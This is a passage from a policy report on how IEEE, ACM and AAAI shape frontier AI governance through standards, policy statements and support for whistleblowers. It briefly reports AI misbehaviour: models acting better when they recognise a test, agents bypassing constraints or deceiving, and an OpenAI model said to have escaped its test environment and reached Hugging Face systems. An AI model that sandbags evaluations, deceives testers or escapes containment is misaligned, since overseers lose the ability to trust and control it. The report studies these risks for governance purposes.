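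P3395 is still unfinished, and its first four years end in 2027. Early on, the working group produced a series of white papers. *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the stability of global infrastructure. It uses the faulty CrowdStrike security update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024 to illustrate how an AI failure might spread. The third paper, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), carries a notice that it is neither an IEEE standard nor a consensus document.

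Other projects deal with evaluation. P3419 will provide a framework for evaluating large language models whose principles include safety, versatility, intelligence and efficiency, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*. In January 2026 IEEE published IEEE 3378, which specifies tasks and metrics for evaluating large deep learning models. In April a working group approved a first draft of a method for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems, as IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* reports.

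P7022, the *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* that IEEE authorised in March 2026, covers generative and agentic AI in businesses. It will include metrics for how often a system makes unsupported claims or uses a tool inappropriately, and will require continuous monitoring. However, it expressly excludes "multi-step autonomous planning controls" and mechanisms for correcting an agent's behaviour.

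Most of IEEE's AI work is about particular industries. Between June and September 2026, its board authorised 51 new projects, according to IEEE SA (2026). At least ten concern AI, including projects on mineral exploration and on devices that hold the jaw forward during sleep. The 16 new standards it approved in the same period include one for AI systems that generate digital clothes. The volunteers who propose projects choose problems in their own industries, and few of those industries train frontier models.

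### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The notices in IEEE 7000 describe the use of any IEEE standard as "wholly voluntary", but some IEEE standards are almost impossible to avoid. No law makes phone manufacturers follow IEEE 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi, yet a phone built without it could not connect to anyone's Wi-Fi router. Safety standards lack this advantage. An AI model that hasn't been tested for safety works just as well for most customers, so someone else has to press developers to follow the standards.

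A legislature can write a technical standard into law by citing it. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 required state regulators to consider adopting a rule that cited IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting solar panels and other small generators to the grid. Many states now require the standard. The act's citation included any future amendments by IEEE, so engineers could update the technical details without going back to Congress. This approach would suit frontier AI, where legal definitions go out of date quickly.

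Governments can also require the products they buy to meet a standard. American federal agencies must buy accessible software, under rules that incorporate a web accessibility standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, another private body. Companies impose standards on one another by contract. Shops that accept payment cards must follow the card industry's data security standard because their agreements with banks require it. A cloud provider could refuse to host a model whose developer did not meet a standard, although the largest providers also invest in frontier developers or build models themselves.

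Insurers have a financial reason to care about standards. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, which tested electrical equipment, because they were paying for the fires that faulty equipment caused. An insurer could ask for evidence of safety tests before covering an AI developer, but it would need to estimate the losses, and there is little past experience to help it price a catastrophe. A very large developer may also choose to insure itself.

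Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that would have received weather warnings. Most tugs had no radios of this kind, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be careless. A published IEEE test for dangerous capabilities could likewise count against a developer that skipped it. Meeting a standard is not a complete defence, though. IEEE SA advertises reduced liability as a benefit of its *AI Ethics Certification*, but IEEE tells users of its standards to rely on their own judgement in exercising reasonable care.

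### Standards under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a strong legal reason to follow voluntary standards. The act imposes broad requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to prove that its approach meets the requirements.

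CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

EU law gives the job of writing these standards to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, so IEEE can't write them itself. An IEEE standard can still become a European one if ISO and the IEC adopt it and the European bodies then adopt the international version. ISO and the IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 under a fast-track agreement. Even if the European bodies did the same, companies that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the act only if the Commission also accepted the standard as meeting the act's requirements.

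A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. No European standard yet covers these models, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Developers can use the code to show that they comply until a standard replaces it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

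### Three frontier norms

A useful frontier standard would have to specify the three norms below. Judging by their published scopes, none of IEEE's standards or projects does so yet.

| Norm | Nearest IEEE work | EU code of practice | Developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | P3395 and P3419, both unfinished | Developers must define measurable risk tiers | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
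| Protection of model weights | General security standards | Developers must state which attackers they aim to keep out | Security increases with capability |
| Conditions for halting training | IEEE 7009, on systems that fail in operation | Developers may continue only if they judge the risks acceptable | Conditions vary |

IEEE could start its work on thresholds by comparing existing ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or tell whether a model has crossed one. The researchers propose a method for deriving common minimum thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate the expected harm from a model, taking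 into account how people could misuse it and how the developer releases it. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence, so a balloting group would have much to debate.

Some company thresholds are still incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy as saying that, for capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". Anthropic planned to assess those risks as it went along and specify both in a later version. This is candid, and it may be sensible while the science is immature, but nobody can check a model against a threshold until the company defines it.

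Protecting weights is probably the easiest of the three to standardise, because much of it is ordinary computer security. In 2026 IEEE approved a standard for "zero trust" security, in which a network checks every request instead of trusting anyone already inside it. That would help a developer, but the standard does not specify how strong an attacker the defences must withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites that report together with the US Department of Energy's security rules. IEEE could turn RAND's levels into requirements that an auditor can check, and a law or contract could then specify which level a developer must reach.

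Halting training is the hardest to standardize because, although stopping is simple to engineer, people disagree about when to do it. IEEE 7009 can help engineers check that a shutdown mechanism works, but it doesn't specify when a developer should use it, for example if a half-trained model starts to deceive its testers. The EU code goes further by linking continued development to a judgement that the risks are acceptable, but the developer makes that judgement under criteria it wrote itself. A regulator can challenge those criteria, and would have a stronger case if it could cite a standard that most of the field had approved.

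The code applies to the company and is backed by fines, but it lets the developer set the most important numbers. An IEEE standard could supply those numbers, but it would have no force until someone adopted it. IEEE would do best to begin with methods: how to test for a given capability, how much effort testers must make, and what they must report. Developers could accept these without first agreeing on how much risk is too much. If IEEE matched the pace of its fastest recent work on language models, a project authorised in early 2027 would finish in mid-2028. By then, developers would have replaced the models the drafters had in mind. A standard for reporting tests would be more likely to remain useful than one that specified a particular test and a passing score.

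## Policy statements and public advice

An IEEE standard takes years to draft and ballot, but a committee can publish a statement on AI policy within weeks. The statement is not binding, so it has an effect only if a legislator, official or company acts on it. Their decision depends on how specific the request is and how much they respect whoever makes it.

### Who drafts, who approves and who speaks

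According to ACM, its Technology Policy Council oversees its policy work worldwide, while a US committee and a European committee deal with governments. ACM's Council or its Executive Committee must approve any official ACM position. ACM asks readers to attribute European committee documents without that approval to the committee, not to ACM.

Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts each document and the wider US committee comments on it. ACM's management and the US committee's five-person executive, which is separate from ACM's Executive Committee, then give final approval. ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair, who choose two more members, and the previous chair is the fifth.

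The process used to be less centralised. Under ACM's *Operating Procedures of the U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (2021), the committee's members elected the two at-large members. A simple majority of a larger group, which included every subcommittee chair and every former chair, could approve a position, and the rules did not require management's approval. ACM's managers might hesitate to approve a statement that criticised large technology companies because it could put income from conferences and publishing at risk, though there is no evidence that they have blocked one.

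IEEE-USA, IEEE's American policy arm, approves position statements in more stages. A volunteer committee prepares the statement, the vice president for government relations and a council review it, a communications review follows, and IEEE-USA's board votes. The statement represents only IEEE-USA. According to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), a position for the whole of IEEE needs approval from its Board of Directors, and smaller units may take positions within their own region or subject if they do not contradict IEEE's global policies.

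These bodies draw on a small pool of volunteers. Jeanna Matthews chaired the AI subcommittee of ACM's US committee in 2023–24, and IEEE-USA lists Matthews as one of its AI committee's two chairs. Officials may overestimate how many people support a document. ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) begins by citing more than 50,000 American members, but the committee that sent it had just over 130.

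### What charity law allows

As American charities, ACM and IEEE cannot support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying cannot be a substantial part of their work. Because "substantial" is vague, the law lets most charities choose a dollar limit on lobbying instead. The limit rises with a charity's spending on charitable purposes, reaching its maximum of $1 million a year when that spending is about $17 million. Both societies spend far more than that, so the maximum would apply to either if it chose this option. At most a quarter of the $1 million could go towards urging the public to contact legislators.

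Lobbying also has a narrow legal meaning, roughly taking a side on specific legislation. It excludes comments to an agency on its rules and balanced analysis of a policy question. An ACM committee could tell the Commerce Department that no developer should release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, and none of the cost would count towards the lobbying limit. A letter asking Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act would count, but it would cost little. Charity law may make some officers cautious, but it still allows them to make many specific demands about frontier AI.

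### What the societies have asked for

In June 2023, ACM's US and European committees jointly published eight principles on generative AI. *GenAI* (2023), a post from ACM's special interest group for AI, linked them to "red flags" that people in business, universities and law were raising. The first principle, as summarised in the law firm Baker Botts' *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, is that providers should assess risks and consider ranking them from minimal to unacceptable. The committees also wanted high-risk systems to operate only with a "human in the loop" and a clear consensus among relevant stakeholders that the benefits would substantially outweigh the harms.

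Taken literally, the consensus requirement would have been among the strictest rules on AI anywhere. But the committees did not specify who the stakeholders were or how to establish that they agreed. The remaining principles covered copyright, personal data, error correction, transparency, auditing, environmental impact and security. They are now mostly of historical interest, since it is much harder to keep a human in the loop with an agent that works alone for hours than with a chatbot that waits for each question.

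IEEE-USA briefly went further. In July 2023 its president suggested in a letter to the White House that certain high-risk AI systems should need registration and a licence before deployment (Palacio, 2023). The letter listed both this and mandatory disclosure under voluntary self-regulation, so the idea may not have been thought through. Four months later IEEE-USA's board adopted a formal position, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which does not call for licences.

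In its formal position, IEEE-USA calls on the US government to pass laws that make designers, developers and deployers accountable for harm and deny them immunity. Such laws would conflict with Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from some lawsuits. IEEE-USA also wants organisations to audit their AI systems, and wants the government to clarify when outsiders may reverse engineer a company's system to evaluate it.

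In a less prominent request that bears directly on frontier models, IEEE-USA asked for mechanisms to account for features of AI systems that could cause testing to "misinform decision makers" about the risk of deploying them. One such feature is a model's tendency to behave better when it recognises a test. IEEE-USA did not specify what the mechanisms should be or how well they should work.

IEEE-USA's later requests have leaned towards competitiveness. Its *Priority Issues* (2025) lists ten priorities on AI, data and privacy, including expanding the workforce, reducing bias and helping people tell what is possible from "what is hype". None mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control. On 23 June 2026, IEEE-USA (2026) urged the House science committee to pass two bills. One would give researchers and students access to expensive computing, and the other would help train people to build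 and evaluate trustworthy AI. Its main argument was competition, particularly with China.

IEEE-USA wrote about the two bills before the committee eleven days after the Commerce Department applied the export controls that took Anthropic's best models off the market. It did not mention the controls, which is not surprising because it was addressing the bills. Better access to computing could help academics test models independently, but neither bill would restrain a frontier developer.

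ACM's European committee has come closest to the concerns of the frontier AI debate. Its October 2025 policy brief, *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), warns that badly specified goals can lead AI agents to take dangerous shortcuts, bypass constraints or act deceptively. It also covers job losses, cyberattacks, emotional dependence on AI companions and the resources that AI consumes. Gerhard Schimpf, a co-author, said in ACM's press release that AI systems with the potential to "move beyond human control" had become a reality.

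Bellogín and colleagues want the EU to move from approving a product once to supervising it continuously. Co-author Jun Pang explained in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that current rules assume an approved system will keep behaving as expected, but an agent may change or interact with other agents in ways nobody foresaw during certification. This is a good reason for continuous supervision, though for frontier models it would have to begin before release, since developers' own staff use the models first.

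The main recommendations in ACM's press release for the brief, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), include amending the EU's AI Act and adding controls that work while a system is running. They do not include a test that a developer must run or a result that should stop a release.

ACM also publishes TechBriefs, short bulletins written mainly for policymakers, whose subjects in 2026 include AI-assisted programming and agentic AI. ACM (2024) says their primary purpose is to inform rather than to advocate specific policies, so they are unlikely to contain demands on developers. Readers had downloaded TechBriefs more than 61,000 times by mid-2024, or roughly 6,000 per issue, but the download count does not show how many of those readers worked for a legislator.

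Only a small share of this work concerns catastrophic risk or loss of control. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (Medsker, 2024) lists 11 policy documents. Seven concern AI, on subjects such as copyright, election advertising and drug development. Only one of these, on the G7's principles for advanced AI, is mainly about the most capable systems. ACM lists 21 documents from its European committee between January 2023 and June 2025. Two are comments on drafts of the EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk, and a few others touch on related subjects, such as the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act.

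### Two open letters

Two open letters, neither from a professional society, played a larger part in the frontier AI debate of 2025 and 2026 than the societies' own statements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, launched the first in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Supporters also include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of ACM's Turing Award.

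The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out in July with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

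| Document | Main risks | Who should act | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM committees' 2023 principles | Errors, privacy, copyright | Providers and lawmakers | Hard, since key terms are undefined |
| IEEE-USA, 2023 position | Bias, privacy, accidents | US government | Easy for new laws, hard for broad aims |
| Bellogín and colleagues | Deception, loss of control, misuse, job losses | EU policymakers | Easy to see a change in the law, hard to judge if it is enough |
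| IEEE-USA, 2026 letter | Falling behind competitors | US Congress | Easy, since the bills pass or fail |
| Superintelligence statement | Loss of control, extinction, job losses | Unspecified | Hard, since nobody has defined "consensus" |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Runaway AI research | US government | Hard, since "support" could mean very little |

Neither letter is much more precise than the societies' documents. The employees asked only for work on the means of slowing down, not for an actual slowdown. Their letter stood out because people who decide how fast to build these systems had signed it. Few members of a society make such decisions, and its committees have to find wording that can pass several rounds of review, whereas an open letter needs only its signers' agreement.

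The superintelligence statement leaves open how to tell whether scientists agree, and a society could help with that. AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research, for example, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report in March 2025. About 70 per cent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until full control mechanisms existed. AI has advanced so much since then that a new survey could give quite different results.

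It is unclear whether ACM, IEEE or AAAI has taken a position on pacing since the employees' letter came out. If ACM has not, its members could petition for a vote.

### The missile defence dispute

ACM had to decide how far to involve itself in a similar argument in the 1980s. In March 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its software would have had to pick out thousands of warheads among decoys, direct weapons at them within minutes, and work the first time.

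David Parnas, who later argued for licensing software engineers, joined a government panel on the system's computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He argued in a set of short essays that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, because its designers could not know in advance how Soviet weapons and decoys would behave, could not test the system under realistic conditions, and would have no time to fix mistakes during an attack. Parnas had long consulted for the US Navy, so supporters of the programme could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of all military work. The remaining panel members concluded that the software was feasible if the system's parts could operate largely independently.

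Most of the organised opposition from computer scientists came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that researchers in California started in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war. It arranged public debates, including one at MIT in October 1985 in which Parnas argued against supporters of the programme.

ACM was more reserved. In an October 1984 resolution, its Council warned that computer systems "can and do fail" and that reliability is especially critical where failure would put the public at extreme risk. It listed military weapons and defence systems as one example among several. ACM then helped critics reach other computer scientists by sponsoring an online forum on computer risks, where engineers argued at length about missile defence, and by reprinting Parnas's essays in its magazine. It does not appear to have taken a position on the programme itself.

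Physicists asked more of their society, and the American Physical Society convened a panel with access to classified research on lasers and particle beams, the programme's most futuristic weapons. In 1987 the panel reported that several key technologies needed to improve at least a hundredfold and that it would take a decade or more of research to find out whether such weapons could work. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the software and found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

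The United States never built the system Reagan described. Cost and the end of the Cold War were major reasons, so it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed. But the government gave the physicists' panel access to evidence that the public could not see, and the panel could base its findings on that evidence. ACM could convene a similar panel on frontier AI, with access to developers' unpublished test results, if the companies agreed to share them or a government required it.

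### Traces of influence

A few public records show that the societies' advice on AI has reached officials. IEEE-USA records testimony in January 2020 to a New York City Council committee about automated decision systems in city agencies. ACM reported that the European Commission's scientific advisers had cited two of its policy papers, one of them on algorithmic transparency, in a report on cybersecurity. Such citations show that officials read the papers, but an adviser may cite a paper to support a view they already held.

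The effects of comments to agencies are even harder to trace. The federal standards agency NIST published its AI risk framework in January 2023, about a year and a half after ACM's US committee commented on the plan, but many other organisations had also sent comments. The European committee's comments on the EU's code of practice came closest to shaping a rule for frontier developers. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, so one committee's effect on the final text would be hard to isolate. The brief on agentic AI called for a stronger AI Act but had no obvious early effect. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

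ACM's advice on voting machines is a more encouraging precedent. In 2004, when many American counties were buying touchscreen machines that kept no paper record, ACM recommended that voters be able to inspect a physical record of their vote. The recommendation came from the whole society, not just its US committee. Nearly all American votes now leave a paper record. Many other organisations also pressed for this, and fear of foreign interference after the 2016 election probably did more to persuade states. But ACM's recommendation was easy to act on because any election official could see whether a machine complied.

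ACM could recommend just as plainly that frontier AI developers publish the results of their dangerous-capability tests on the version they are releasing by the day of release. Members who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still support this recommendation, and a journalist could check whether a company had complied.

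## Support for members who refuse work or report danger

When a company keeps its test results private, its employees may be the only people who know that a model is dangerous. ACM and IEEE ask their members to report such dangers, but an engineer who does so can lose their job, company shares and, if they hold a work visa, the right to stay in the country. IEEE occasionally supported such members against their employers until the late 1990s. AI employees who want help today mostly have to go to whistleblowing charities.

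### Duty, advice, protection and material help

A duty to report requires members to tell someone about a danger. Advice helps them decide whom to tell and what evidence they need. Protection from retaliation, which usually has to come from the law, stops an employer from punishing them or compensates them if they are punished. Material help can be money, a lawyer, an expert witness or a public statement of support. A society can impose a duty at no expense to itself, but if it does nothing more, its members bear the risks and expenses of reporting.

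| | ACM | IEEE | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Any signs of risk that might result in harm | Factors that might endanger the public | Same as ACM |
| Advice | General guidance in the code | How to report misconduct within IEEE | None apparent beyond the code |
| Protection from employers | None it can enforce | None it can enforce | None it can enforce |
| Material help | None apparent | The Board may offer support | None apparent |

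The societies' codes also include rules for managers. The 1999 software engineering code prohibits managers from punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project, and IEEE's own code forbids retaliation. But an engineer whose manager broke these rules could not complain through IEEE's reporting line, which does not cover members' employers.

People who report misconduct inside IEEE get more help. IEEE forbids retaliation against anyone who in good faith raises a concern about its affairs, and the IEEE Computer Society has volunteer "trusted listeners" at its conferences.

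### The San Francisco engineers and the 1975 brief

IEEE's support for members began with the case of three engineers at San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee found faults in the design of its automatic train control. When their supervisors did nothing, they took their concerns to senior managers and a member of BART's board, and BART fired them in 1972. That October, a few weeks after the system opened, a control fault sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont station and injured several people.

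In March 1974 an IEEE committee on the social implications of technology voted unanimously for IEEE to back the three engineers. The committee's leading figure was Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist. The committee also wanted permanent ways to help such members, including mediation, published investigations, lawsuits and public condemnation of unfair employers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*.

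In early 1975, IEEE's lawyers filed an amicus brief, a legal argument submitted by an outsider to the case. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the engineers had to show that BART had broken a legal rule. IEEE argued that engineers are obliged to protect public safety, and that the law should treat this obligation as part of every engineer's employment contract, even if it was unwritten. An employer would then breach the contract if it dismissed an engineer wholly or largely for protecting the public. IEEE also asked the court to admit evidence about professional ethics so that a jury could hear what the profession expected of its members.

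The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the argument. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* credits the brief with bringing about the settlement. The brief may have helped, but the engineers also had another reason to settle, because they had at first denied to their managers that they were behind the complaints, which could have hurt them in front of a jury.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's highest court accepted that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express such policy. The doctor who sued still lost, partly because the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid the drug research she objected to. A court could easily find ACM's "Avoid harm" too general as well. California's courts look for the policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic could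 not rely on ACM's code alone.

### Edgerton, Castro and the hotline

After the BART case, IEEE had to decide whether its code of ethics was only a basis for disciplining members or also a reason to defend them. In 1977 members of its Board wanted to use the code only for discipline, while its US activities board wanted to use it for both. The two sides compromised in 1978 by creating a Member Conduct Committee, the forerunner of today's conduct committee, to discipline and defend members.

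Virginia Edgerton was the first member it helped. She had warned that a new police dispatch system would degrade New York City's 911 emergency service, and lost her job. IEEE's Board agreed to support her in 1978 or 1979 (accounts differ). The conduct committee did not publicise the decision, so Unger's committee did. A public finding that an engineer's warning had merit can help the engineer find work again.

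In 1983 Unger wrote guidelines for engineers who dissent on ethical grounds. He advised them to establish the technical facts first, argue calmly, keep records, raise problems early with the lowest level of management that could fix them, and resign only as a last resort.

IEEE's support was most active in the mid-1990s. From 1995, members had to agree to the code of ethics when they renewed. In 1996 a new ethics committee opened a telephone hotline. Volunteers ran it at no cost to IEEE, and each took questions in their own specialty. One caller was Salvador Castro, an engineer whose employer had fired him after he tried to get a design defect in an infant incubator fixed. A volunteer medical engineer met Castro, reviewed his claim and found that it had merit. The case then went through the conduct committee to the Board, which voted to support Castro and to enter the case when it reached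 court. ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* dates this to 1998, which is more plausible than the date in *IEEE Ethics*, about ten years after Edgerton's case, because the hotline did not exist then.

This support was rare even at its best. In *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs*, Elden, Larsen and colleagues (2017) counted only three cases, presumably those of the BART engineers, Edgerton, and Castro.

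### How IEEE's support ended

IEEE dismantled most of this in 1997 and 1998. Its Board and executive committee closed the hotline, ended a series of ethics articles in the member magazine, and removed Unger and other supporters of the programme from the ethics and conduct committees. Volunteers had also planned a fund to help members in disputes with employers, but never launched it. In 1998 Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who then chaired the conduct committee, proposed a service that would offer advice, mediation and expert investigation, but the Board never adopted it. Wally Read, another former president on the committee, thought IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between employees and employers.

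IEEE adopted Read's view in its rules. In the early 2000s a bylaw barred the committee from advising individuals, and in 2005 IEEE added a sentence to the committee's operations manual that kept the committee out of "employee-employer disputes". Charles Turner, who chaired the committee from 2000 to 2002, later recalled that a staff member screened requests for support before the committee saw them, if it saw them at all.

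Almost all of this history comes from people who ran the programme and later campaigned to bring it back, especially Walter Elden, a retired engineer who had served on the conduct committee. They report that IEEE never published its reasons for ending the programme, and there appears to be no detailed account from those who ended it. There were reasonable arguments against the programme. A volunteer who gave bad advice by telephone could expose IEEE to a lawsuit, and a society that took employees' side in disputes might look like a trade union, although IEEE's constitution rules out collective bargaining. Elden and his colleagues saw a bias against employees and wanted future committees to balance executives with more junior staff.

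IEEE's formal policy still provided for support throughout this period. The January 2017 edition required a member to send IEEE, within two years of the incident, a notarised statement identifying the parts of the code at issue. The committee then had 120 days to investigate, unless the president allowed more. Before contacting the employer, it had to send a letter disclaiming any intention to bargain over pay or conditions. This letter largely dealt with the worry that IEEE would be acting like a union, so the 2005 ban was broader than it needed to be. Elden also argued that the ban was invalid because an operations manual cannot override the bylaws and policies above it.

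### What changed after 2017

In 2017 Karen Bartleson, then IEEE's president, referred Elden's challenge to a temporary committee on ethics programmes. Elden and colleagues asked the committee to lift both restrictions and set up an advice service, with independent experts to examine technical disputes and mediators to settle them. According to ETHW, the Board voted that November to restore both advice and support. But Elden wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the "dark period" was still going on more than 20 years after it began, which would be after the vote. Perhaps the Board approved a change that never took effect.

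IEEE's documents show a partial change. Under its 2022 bylaws, IEEE "may offer support" to engineers and scientists whose livelihood is at risk because they followed the code. The Board decides each case, can publish findings in the person's favour, and can file court briefs limited to issues of ethical principle. IEEE's *Committee Vision and Mission* still lists requests for support among the conduct committee's tasks. The ban on the committee giving advice now covers only advice about complaints.

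But The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) describes an overhaul of the reporting system without mentioning members in trouble with their employers. There appears to be no public record of IEEE supporting anyone against an employer since Castro. An AI engineer who lost their job for reporting a danger could still apply for support, and the Board would have to decide what its bylaw means.

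### A hazard covered by a confidentiality agreement

ACM's guidance on reporting takes up only a few sentences of clause 1.2, including a warning that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". The warning is sensible, because a false alarm wastes the time of the few officials who understand frontier models, and a public report with too much detail could help an attacker. But ACM does not specify how sure a member must be, so a nervous employee may keep checking instead of reporting. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains a more useful legal test, which is whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same thing in the same circumstances.

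*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts a recent cybersecurity test in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose a network engineer at another AI developer in San Francisco finds a similar flaw before any model has used it. Their manager wants to finish three more weeks of tests before repairing the flaw. The engineer belongs to ACM and IEEE and has signed a confidentiality agreement.

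Following Unger's guidelines and ACM's warning, the engineer should first confirm that the flaw is real, ideally with a colleague who is allowed to see the system, because there may be a second barrier they do not know about. They should explain the danger to the manager in writing and propose an inexpensive precaution, such as disconnecting the test machines until the flaw is repaired. If the manager refuses, they should go to the company's security or safety staff, and then to its senior leaders.

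Unger's advice to keep records is still wise, but it now needs care, because an engineer who copies confidential files to a personal computer gives the company a good reason to fire them. A dated note of who said what, without technical secrets, is safer, and a lawyer can advise on the rest.

If the leaders do nothing, the societies offer little further guidance. ACM does not identify the "appropriate authorities" to whom members may disclose confidential evidence, or specify how long to wait before approaching them. IEEE could in theory support the engineer, but only once their livelihood or professional duties were in jeopardy. Its investigation could take 120 days under the 2017 policy, and the tests would be over in three weeks.

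At this point the engineer needs a lawyer. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who suspects a violation can therefore get legal advice despite the confidentiality agreement. It is less clear whether the law protects an engineer who reveals trade secrets to discuss a dangerous flaw that breaks no law.

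### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Three sets of rules deal with AI more directly, but one is a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 |
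| Who is protected | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors and some others |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The company, authorities, and sometimes the public |

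SB 53 might not protect the network engineer. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) mainly criticizes late amendments for narrowing who was eligible. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a company could argue that running a network is a different job. The danger must also involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several routes listed in the law. One is a model escaping its developer's control, but the engineer would still need reasonable cause to believe that this flaw could lead to harm on that scale.

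The engineer may have a better option under California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company has told the public that it tests dangerous models in isolation, the engineer could report that statement as a possible violation. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees.

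The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would protect the engineer much more clearly. It covers any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

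The bill protects people who provide information or assist investigations, but does not mention people who refuse to do dangerous work. Ganz and Koch would protect people who refuse orders that require them to break the law, but not an engineer who refuses to run a lawful but reckless test. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill might not cover some evaluators contracted to test frontier models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The bill's list of recipients does not include professional societies or journalists, so it would not protect an employee who sent confidential evidence to ACM.

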